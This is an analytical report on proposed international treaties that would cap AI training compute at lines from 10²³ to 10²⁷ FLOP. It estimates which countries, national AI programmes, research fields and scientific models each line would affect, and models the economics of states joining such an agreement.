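American companies would bear most of the financial loss from a line at the frontier. Counting models instead of financial losses includes more countries, because a university or a small state programme can train a model above the lower lines for a few million dollars. The number of countries affected falls quickly as the line rises.

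| Training compute above | Known models | Developers | Countries and territories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | At least 324 (May 2025) | Not counted | 20 (September 2026) |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 to 100 (mid-2025) | Not counted | At least 7 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33, plus up to 22 uncertain cases (mid-2025) | 12 | 4 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 (mid-2025) | 2 | 1 |

Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The United States produced 26, China four, France two and Saudi Arabia one. Seven of the twelve developers are American. The others are ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Only two models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI labels the second figure speculative.

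Scher and colleagues gave a rough range for the count at 10²⁴ FLOP, without a breakdown by country. Switzerland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have each produced a model between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. With the four countries above the higher line, at least seven countries have produced models that the lower line would catch.

A line at 10²³ FLOP would catch many more models and countries. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number of models at 324 or more. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's records up to September 2026, lists 20 countries and territories, including Bulgaria, Finland, Poland and Ukraine. India is absent, although the 2026 records are incomplete. A model counts for every country where one of its authors works, so a state can appear on the list because one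 of its universities helped with a foreign project.

### How the counts are made

Epoch AI searches the releases of companies that own enough hardware, the top of the benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. It cannot count a model that nobody has announced. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data, the estimate takes one multiplication:

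training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Switzerland's Apertus is a convenient example, because its developers, the federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre, published both numbers in 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about

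6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is six times the lowest proposed ban and a little under two thirds of the 10²⁵ threshold.

The formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token, which can be far fewer than its advertised total. DeepSeek-V3, the base of DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. It is almost ten times as large as Apertus but took about half as much computation to train. A government's promise of a trillion-parameter model is therefore not enough to tell which line the model would cross.

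Many developers publish neither number. For most of those, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When it checked the method on models with known figures, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of these models had used slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the method put both above that line. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵.

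Such errors matter little for the American total but much more for other countries' totals. Four of the seven models from other countries are no more than 20 per cent above the line: Aramco's Metabrain, the first Mistral Large, Z.ai's GLM-4 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. Epoch AI estimated these four from their size, data or cost, which is more reliable than inferring compute from scores. Even so, Saudi Arabia would drop off the list if Metabrain had used a tenth less compute. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below 10²⁵ FLOP, though it cannot rule out that they are above it. A treaty would require developers to report their own figures, so this uncertainty affects predictions of who would be caught more than it affects enforcement.

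The lists also count training runs, not products. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further post-training. A treaty that licensed each version separately would cover many more releases than these totals include.

### The number of models above a fixed line

In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many notable models (those widely cited, widely used or the best of their time) would pass each threshold. It extrapolated from trends in the size of the largest training run, the number of notable models each year and how compute is spread among them. Its median projection was about ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2026, 30 at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. For 2027, its conservative scenario gave about ten models and its aggressive scenario about 80.

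The limited evidence since then suggests that 30 was too high. The projection assumed that the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, that implies a run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year later. Epoch AI's general summary of its findings still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a run it identifies as the probable source of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Both figures are below the trend.

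Developers may also have had less reason to make single training runs larger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The number of notable models did not grow as expected either. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 for 2025, down from 98 the year before, whereas the projection assumed growth of 18 per cent a year. But the report also finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the parameter counts, data sizes and training times of their most resource-intensive models. Any of them could have trained several models above 10²⁶ FLOP that do not appear in a public count.

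A slower start would delay the crowding above the line but not prevent it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. In Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030, only 11 of that year's models use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run, so most of the 235 models above 10²⁶ would be well behind the frontier. A line that only a few American companies have crossed can, within a few years, catch ordinary work by developers in other countries who are behind the frontier.

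### National programmes

Governments mean different things by sovereign AI. Some pay to train a national model, while others mainly want data centres on their own soil. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that most such projects still depend heavily on foreign technology, most of it American, and concludes that for most countries sovereignty means choosing which dependencies to accept.

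The next table compares eight programmes with the lines. The budgets are those governments announced at the start, and the FLOP figures for South Korea, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates come from the formula above.

| Programme | Large training run | Public support | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (LG's EXAONE 4.0, 2025) | About 530 billion won ($380 million) for a foundation-model project | Domestic models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best |
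| India | No model above 10²³ in Our World in Data's list | 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission | Domestic models and cheap computing for Indian developers |
| Switzerland | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Apertus, 2025) | Staff and computing time at public institutions | A fully open model in many languages |
| France | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Mistral Large 2, 2024) | Mistral is private; the state investment bank holds shares | A European alternative to American developers |
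| United Arab Emirates | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Falcon 180B, 2023) | Abu Dhabi's government funds the institute that built Falcon | Open models and a regional computing hub |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Aramco's Metabrain) | State-owned companies, including Humain, founded in 2025 | Data centres and Arabic-language models |
| Japan | At least one model above 10²³ FLOP | Subsidised computing through the GENIAC programme | Domestic foundation models |
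| EU gigafactories | None yet | A planned fund of €20 billion | Several sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each |

These runs show the minimum each country has trained, since some are two or three years old and larger ones may exist. That is enough to show what the lowest line would do. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped the Swiss, Korean, Emirati, French and Saudi models in the table. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also put the smaller programmes under supervision. Under it, all 20 countries and territories in Our World in Data's list have trained a model that would need at least the consent of American and Chinese inspectors.

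The loss would be smaller for a programme that adapts foreign models. The same draft allows 10²³ FLOP of post-training on an existing model. For a model the size of Apertus, that pays for

10²³ ÷ (6 × 7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹¹ tokens,

or 240 billion. A government could use that much text to improve a model's command of a national language or its knowledge of local law. It could not claim to have built the model, which is often the reason for the programme. Data centres that only run models would keep their customers, so the Gulf states' plans to host computing would suffer much less than their plans to train.

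A ban at 10²⁵ FLOP would still have caught Mistral and Aramco, but not the Swiss, Korean or Emirati models. Successors to those models would have had little room to grow. Switzerland's next Apertus could use at most 1.6 times as much computation as its predecessor, and Korea's next EXAONE at most 3.7 times as much.

No model in the table was trained with close to 10²⁷ FLOP, and public budgets of this size would not pay for one. At the prices Denain and Wu assumed, South Korea's 530 billion won would pay for at most three runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and possibly not one. India's whole five-year budget would barely cover the lowest cost estimate for one run at 10²⁷ FLOP, and that budget also has to pay for data, training courses and start-ups.

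Limits on processing speed would affect these countries sooner than the high training limit would. Alps, the public supercomputer where Swiss researchers trained Apertus, has more than 10,000 chips of the H100's generation, which puts it slightly over the limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path*. Apertus itself used less than a hundredth of the training compute that the same plan would allow. A European gigafactory with 100,000 H100s would run at ten times that speed limit and exactly at the 10²⁰ cap in *Keep the Future Human*. With newer chips, it would exceed that cap too. With the H100s running at 35 per cent of peak speed, it would need about a month to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and eleven months to reach 10²⁷. The European plan therefore conflicts with the high lines years before any European model would.

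### China's position

China is much closer to the United States in the number of models than in computing power. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025. South Korea follows with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows, with figures up to August 2026, that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in the same database.

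Estimates of China's share of the world's AI chips vary with what they include. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of all the computing power in the country. A May 2025 count of large clusters put China's share of world performance at 15 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such cluster data as a lower bound for China because they cover only verified systems.

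Domestic production will not close the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory, which American export controls restrict.

The difference is clearest at the largest sites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much heat these could remove, and so how much power the computers could draw. They used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents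 in operation, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

If Horinger's chips worked together on one training run at 35 per cent of their peak speed, the site would reach each line after the following time:

| Line | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
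|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 weeks | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 13 months | 4 weeks |

These times are optimistic for Horinger, because its buildings stand in separate zones and probably serve many customers. They also don't set a limit on Chinese developers, who can combine several sites or rent chips abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site in early 2028, which would cut the time to reach the highest line to about eight months.

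A ban at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP would stop work that several Chinese companies already do. At 10²⁷, a ban would at first stop mainly American companies, and China could use that time to catch up. The speed limits complicate this, because Horinger as a whole exceeds the limit in *A Narrow Path* by a factor of eight but is still under the limit in *Keep the Future Human*.

### Present loss and lost ambition

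A line can stop a state's developers from making models, research and products that they make now, or it can rule out ones that they plan or that the government wants to keep possible. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would stop work that Swiss developers already do, while a training ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would affect only what they or their government hope to do later.

How far off that ambition is depends on how fast a programme increases its training compute. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the Swiss kept that pace, they would reach 10²⁷ FLOP a little more than three years after Apertus, towards the end of 2028. If they only doubled their compute each year, they would need more than seven years. Mistral Large 2 used more compute than Apertus and came out earlier, so at the fivefold pace its successors would reach the line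 around the end of 2026.

Arguably, governments should give little weight to a limit they will not reach for years. Better training methods would let countries behind the frontier get more from the compute they are allowed. South Korea's target is relative to the best models in the world, so it would become easier to meet if those models stopped improving. A ban at 10²⁴ would make the target harder to meet, because existing models trained with a hundred times more compute would stay in use and South Korea could not legally train anything comparable.

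The argument is weaker for a programme whose purpose is independence. The EU wants gigafactories so that European developers can train very large models without relying on American sites, and a freeze on larger training runs would not give them that. The line may also fall, so a programme safely below 10²⁷ FLOP today could be above the new line by the time the government has paid for the chips. A state that joined would give up the chance to change its mind later, when a run of this size may cost much less.

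A line at 10²⁴ FLOP would stop at least seven countries from training models of a size they have already trained. If the line were at 10²⁷, the United States would bear almost all of the present loss, and other countries would object to limits on what they could train in future. Middle powers would therefore probably find the higher line easier to accept, provided that it came without a low limit on processing speed.

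The effect on China would depend largely on how the agreement treated existing models. If the estimate for Mythos 5 is right, an American company has already trained a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. A ban that exempted existing models would leave the United States with a system that no Chinese developer could lawfully match in training compute. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a deployment ban that would avoid this, but it would require turning off one of the most advanced American models.

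## Research output and model sizes: how much science each line would restrict

Counts of national programmes leave out most scientific work because few research groups train models large enough to be counted. A line could still set science back considerably by forbidding research on AI itself, blocking the largest models built for fields such as biology, and preventing discoveries that scientists would have made with better general models.

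### Why a limit on training leads to a limit on research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as chips and training runs, though they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. Their main reason is the threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given level of ability. If it continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 10²² after

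log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

Anyone could then train it on 16 H100s in about a week without telling an inspector. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Steady improvement would give governments time to lower the line, but a jump of that size might not. A different approach to AI that needed few chips would make any FLOP limit useless.

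The same arithmetic applies to the higher lines. If states capped training at 10²⁷ FLOP but did not restrict research, they would have to lower the cap to 10²⁴ over a little more than six years to hold AI's abilities constant. Without a research ban, states that set a high line would therefore have to keep lowering it or accept that AI will keep improving.

### What researchers could no longer do

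The draft restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training methods that evade the limits or work outside monitored facilities, and on more efficient AI chips and how to make them. An international office would classify each topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work if they let the office review it. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. The office could extend the rules to approaches other than machine learning, such as systems modelled on the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

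The list of approved methods for runs above 10²² FLOP would help inspectors enforce the research ban, because an unfamiliar technique in the training code would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. The list would also slow permitted work. A chemist with a new model design would need the office's approval before using it to train a medium-sized model.

Research on particular applications would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. The draft's examples include drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and medical diagnosis. But the boundary is hard to draw, because methods move easily between fields. The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on translation, which could have passed for an application. Biologists now use the same design for proteins, and a cheaper way to train a protein model might work for a chatbot too. Scher and colleagues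 hope the ban would do negligible damage outside AI but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field.

The United States has restricted ideas in this way before, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. Courts have not settled whether that rule violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide. A ban on publishing training methods would raise the same question for many more people.

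### How many researchers the ban would affect

Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their proposal would restrict. They added up the contributors named in the announcements or technical reports for six models or model families, including GPT-5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. Anthropic, xAI and some other developers give no comparable numbers, so Scher and colleagues put the total at top companies at about 5,000. Only a few hundred of these people may be critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. As a broader measure, Scher and colleagues use the roughly 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences.

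These counts are rough because contributor lists can include people who never worked on training methods. They also exclude the chip industry, which the draft restricts separately. The most relevant hardware companies employ around a million people, though perhaps only a few thousand are crucial researchers.

Academics would lose little from the training limits alone. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, companies produced 87, universities produced one, and companies and universities jointly produced five. So at most six had university developers, and some of those may be too small for any proposed ban to cover. Most smaller experiments would also avoid inspection. At MIRI's price, a run at 10²² FLOP costs about $10,000, so a university group can test many ideas below the monitoring threshold.

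The ban on topics would affect far more academics because it applies at any scale. The draft would restrict a doctoral student's work on training language models with a tenth of the computation, even if the student demonstrated the method only on a tiny model. If, for illustration, one in ten conference attendees were an academic working on such methods, the ban would stop 7,000 of them, more than the estimated technical staff of all the top companies. Many other academics study applications or test existing models, and could continue.

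Governments could pay researchers to change fields. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Salaries for several thousand academics would cost very little compared with the companies' losses. But the payments would not replace the lost research. Former AI researchers might also have to let American and Chinese officials interview them, and have their employment monitored.

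### Protein, genome and weather models

Most models built for a single science are far smaller than frontier language models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models, most of them from universities. Known training compute ranges from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest biology runs use about a hundredth as much compute as frontier runs. Only a small part of the database has compute estimates, but developers of large models have good reason to publicise them, so the database probably misses few large models.

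At least two biology models exceed the lowest line. ESM3 works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins, and has produced a new fluorescent protein. Biohub's *ESM3* gives its training compute as just over 10²⁴ FLOP. Evo 2, a model of genomes, has 40 billion parameters, and BioAtlas' *AIDO Cell 1.0* gives its training data as 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA. If each base pair counts as one token, the usual formula gives

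6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Specialised models that predict one property of a protein, such as AlphaFold for structure, take less compute to train than protein language models. Epoch AI finds a roughly tenfold difference between the leading models of each type, which puts the largest specialised ones near 10²³ FLOP.

Weather models can be smaller still. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a global forecasting model published in 2023, for about four weeks on 32 of its TPU v4 chips. Each chip can perform at most 2.75 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run took no more than about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and less than 10²² at the utilisation that Denain and Wu assume. Conventional weather forecasts, which solve the equations of the atmosphere, involve no AI training.

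The table shows how the lines would treat a new model of each size.

| Model | Training compute | Treaty with a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban at 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban at 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (genomes) | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned without a carve-out | Permitted | Permitted |
| ESM3 (proteins) | Just over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned without a carve-out | Permitted | Permitted |
| Largest specialised protein models | About 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Permitted | Permitted |
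| GraphCast (weather) | At most 2 × 10²² FLOP | Probably free of monitoring | Permitted | Permitted |

At present, then, only the lowest line would require an exemption for science, and only for a few models. That could change as scientific models grow. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has recently grown 3.7-fold a year for the leading protein language models and 2.2-fold for the specialised ones. At those rates, specialised models would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three years. Protein language models would grow from the size of ESM3 to 10²⁵ FLOP in less than two years and to 10²⁷ in a little over five. Both growth rates are uncertain, and the plausible range for specialised models is 1.1-fold to 7.4-fold. Epoch AI also thinks that biology lacks good data more than it lacks compute, so a cap might hinder biologists less than these projections suggest.

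Biologists could also do much of their work by adapting old models. About one in five models in the larger database is a fine-tuned version of an existing one, and 58 of those start from ESM-2, an older protein model. The allowance of 10²³ FLOP for post-training would be more than enough for most of this work.

### Who would grant a scientific carve-out

Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could let a medical or scientific project exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or presume approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any member of the Executive Council could veto the exception. A European institute that wanted to train a successor to Evo 2 would therefore need the United States and China to agree, at least until the council had more members.

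Approval would also require giving inspectors access to the training data. They could examine it only under supervision, with a record of what they saw, and could not take copies. A hospital might still hesitate to show patient records to officials of two foreign governments, and a drug company might worry about its trade secrets. These conditions would apply from 10²² FLOP, so they could hinder projects far below the threshold for the ban.

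Biology also raises a danger unrelated to superintelligence, since a model that helps design medicines might help design a pathogen. The 2023 American executive order was stricter with biological models for this reason. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, it required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. In Epoch AI's database, only 1.4 per cent of biological models other than frontier language models have documented safeguards. Evo 2 is an exception because its developers left certain viral sequences out of the training data. A carve-out based only on whether a model could become a superintelligence would exempt many models that biosecurity officials would want to examine.

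### Discoveries made with general models

Scientists increasingly use general frontier models, which every proposed line is meant to limit. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, because a problem's age shows that people had already tried to solve it, and a computer can check the proof.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. On August 1 OpenAI announced results on ten more problems, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026). In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). In October it released several hundred results at once. Williams puts the number at 706, while Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann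 Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) cites a count of 377.

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments.

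Ordinary research has changed too. Epoch AI found that 25 per cent of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April. Only 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial research contribution, and some of the rise may reflect greater willingness to disclose AI use. In biology, 17 per cent of preprints acknowledged using language models, almost as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

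A treaty would not undo these results, and Scher and colleagues would let scientists keep using the models that produced them. Keep the Future Human would bar scientists from using any existing model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP until states raised the cap. Apart from that, science would lose the discoveries that scientists would have made with better models but not with the old ones.

### How far the lost discoveries can be estimated

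Forecasts are a poor guide to that loss. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems are two of the seven Millennium problems, published in 2000 with a million-dollar prize for each. After AI solved its first Millennium problem, superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting events, gave a 10 per cent chance that another would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Experts who could not foresee a discovery a few months away are unlikely to be able to list what a freeze lasting decades would prevent.

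If states had frozen AI in April 2026, just before the Erdős result, mathematicians would probably have lost some of the year's discoveries, but nobody can tell how many April's models could have made with more computing time and better guidance. Torres reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Patient experts may therefore get much more from existing models than they have so far. The rapid rise in acknowledged use also suggests that many mathematicians had only begun to try them. But the draft treaty would restrict research on better ways to run general models, which would limit how far users could improve their methods.

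People would also have found some of the results without AI, but later. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already working on Navier–Stokes when OpenAI announced its solution. Alessandro Masullo had written a proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis of more than 900 pages without AI, though readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours of its release. For results like these, a freeze delays the proof by the years between the AI proof and the human one, and estimating what those years are worth requires economic models.

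The pace of AI progress allows a rough comparison between the lines. If better algorithms add a threefold gain to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI finds, developers improve their models as if compute grew fifteenfold each year. A cap at 10²⁷ FLOP would stop the growth in compute once developers reached it, but leave the algorithmic gain if research stayed free. On a logarithmic scale, the remaining share of progress would be

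log 3 ÷ log 15 ≈ 41 per cent.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, nearly all of it would stop. The research ban therefore matters to science about as much as the training limit. The 41 per cent figure is probably too high in the long run, because developers test new algorithms with large experiments that a cap could make harder. It also measures how much models improve, and nobody knows how many discoveries a given improvement brings.

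Mathematics may be a poor guide to other fields as well. Williams suggests that the ability to solve such problems might not extend far beyond abstract work such as mathematics and coding. A biologist must still run experiments, and better reasoning cannot fully replace missing data. The evidence from 2026 shows that a freeze could hold back mathematics a great deal, but it doesn't support an estimate of how many lives or medicines would be lost.

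### An international project as a substitute

Supporters of a reserved tier can reply that an international body could still make these discoveries if it kept developing models. *A Narrow Path* proposes such a body. The body could work on problems from governments or scientific academies and publish the answers, much as the 1946 plan would have supplied outside scientists with materials for tracers and small research reactors.

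Proofs are well suited to this arrangement because others can check them without using the model. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof the day after he released it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two separate tools confirmed that its theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Several independent programs then checked every step. None of this required access to Claude, so an international project could keep its model restricted and still publish results that anyone can trust.

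Much other science depends on using a model day to day. A biologist who wants help with an experiment needs to ask questions, try the answers and ask again. The project's owners would decide who got that access, which problems came first and what users could publish. States outside the agreement might get no access, since Scher and colleagues suggest that members could bar them from AI services. Even fair owners would have to ration computing time, so a mathematician with an unfashionable idea might face a long wait.

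Scientists already depend to some extent on the companies that own the models. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he and its leaders discussed a constraint on the timing of his announcement. But today a scientist whom one company turns away can try another, and competition gives the companies a reason to attempt hard problems. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and so did two mathematicians, one of them an Anthropic employee, whose result was stronger. A single international project would remove that competition unless it ran rival teams.

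Proponents of the strictest line have a different objection. They regard the most impressive discoveries as a sign of danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, compared the Riemann proof to a private company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium. On that view, an international project could replace the lost science only by using the systems that the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues would allow a global project only once the dangers had receded, so scientists would have only existing models to work with during the halt.

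## Economic models of when costs prevent an agreement

A government that takes this danger seriously must still decide how much income and independence to give up to reduce it. In principle, it should join an agreement if

R + B + P > I + A + qL.

The gains are on the left. R is the value of the reduction in risk from the state's own membership, B is the state's share of the benefits of membership, such as access to an international project's models, and P is the penalties it would suffer outside. The costs are on the right. I is forgone income, A is lost autonomy, q is the chance that other members cheat, and L is what the state would lose if they did.

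### The condition worked for three states

Economists value R using what people will pay to lower their risk of death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses American estimates that value a year of life at about $250,000, six times the average person's annual consumption. For someone with 40 years left to live, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × 40 × 6 = 2.4 years' consumption, or about $100,000. People in poorer countries would give up a smaller share of their consumption for the same reduction in risk. Under one of Jones's assumptions, a year of life is worth 4.25 years' consumption where people consume three quarters as much as Americans.

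The table gives each term as a percentage of one year's national consumption. Only the value of life comes from Jones, and the other numbers are illustrative. They assume an agreement that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The agreement collapses if the leading state refuses, loses a tenth of its effect if the middle power refuses, and loses nothing if the state without an AI industry refuses. Forgone income is 5 per cent of consumption a year for thirty years in the leading state and 1 per cent in the middle power, without discounting. The chance of cheating is 10 per cent.

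| Term | Leading state | Middle power | State without an AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced risk (R) | 240 | 17 | 0 |
| Shared benefits (B) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Penalties avoided (P) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All gains | 240 | 32 | 10 |
| Forgone income (I) | 150 | 30 | 0 |
| Lost autonomy (A) | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Expected loss from cheating (qL) | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| All losses | 210 | 42 | 5 |

The leading state accepts because it believes the agreement would lower the risk by one point. If it expected a reduction of only 0.8 points, R would fall to 192 and it would refuse.

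The middle power refuses to join, although the full reduction in risk is worth 170 to it, because it would get nine tenths of that without joining. It would join if it were offered better access to AI worth more than 10, or if the penalty for refusing rose by more than 10.

The state without an AI industry loses no income by joining, because nobody would have better models to sell it even if it stayed outside. It joins unless it values its autonomy at more than 9. Its refusal would matter more to everyone else if developers could move there to escape the ban.

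### Why few states may join

The environmental economist Scott Barrett studied the middle power's reasoning in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No world government can make a state join a treaty or stay in one, so Barrett asked which treaties enforce themselves, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A simple version has 100 identical countries. Each unit of restraint by any country is worth 1 to every country, and a country that restrains itself by x units pays x²/2. Alone, a country stops at one unit, because a further unit would cost it more than it gains. Treaty members also count each other's gains, so in a treaty with k members each restrains itself by k units. If all 100 joined, each would end up with 5,000, compared with 99.5 without a treaty. But a country that left would still enjoy the restraint of the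 other 99 and end up with 9,801.5. In general, a member that stays instead of leaving changes its own payoff by

−(k − 1)(k − 3) ÷ 2,

which is negative whenever k is above three. The treaty therefore holds at most three members, however many countries there are. With three countries in the world, that is full cooperation. With 100, the three members get 101.5 each, a tiny part of what they could have had. The more countries there are, the more they could gain together and the smaller the share of that gain they achieve.

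Barrett also modeled countries that interact repeatedly and can punish a violator by relaxing their own restraint. This hurts the punishers too, so they may prefer to forgive the violation. The threat of punishment can therefore deter violations only if countries would still want to carry it out after one occurs. In both models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

How far this applies to AI depends partly on the compute threshold. A ban above 10²⁷ FLOP would bind mainly the United States and later China, and the simple model predicts full cooperation among so few countries. A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP would bind at least seven. AI also differs from pollution if a single uncontrolled superintelligence endangers everyone, because a state able to build one could not refuse to join and still rely on other states' restraint to keep it safe.

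Treaties can also change the payoffs. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions could do both, but strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. A threat to cut off AI services to states that refuse to join may also lack credibility, because the suppliers would lose customers. Members can instead offer states a benefit for joining, as nuclear suppliers have done with guaranteed fuel.

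### Montreal and Kyoto

Two environmental treaties offer a rough test of whether national costs and benefits predict which agreements a country accepts. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The US Senate approved it unanimously, and President Reagan ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gases. President George W. Bush rejected it, citing serious harm to the American economy and a 95–0 Senate vote.

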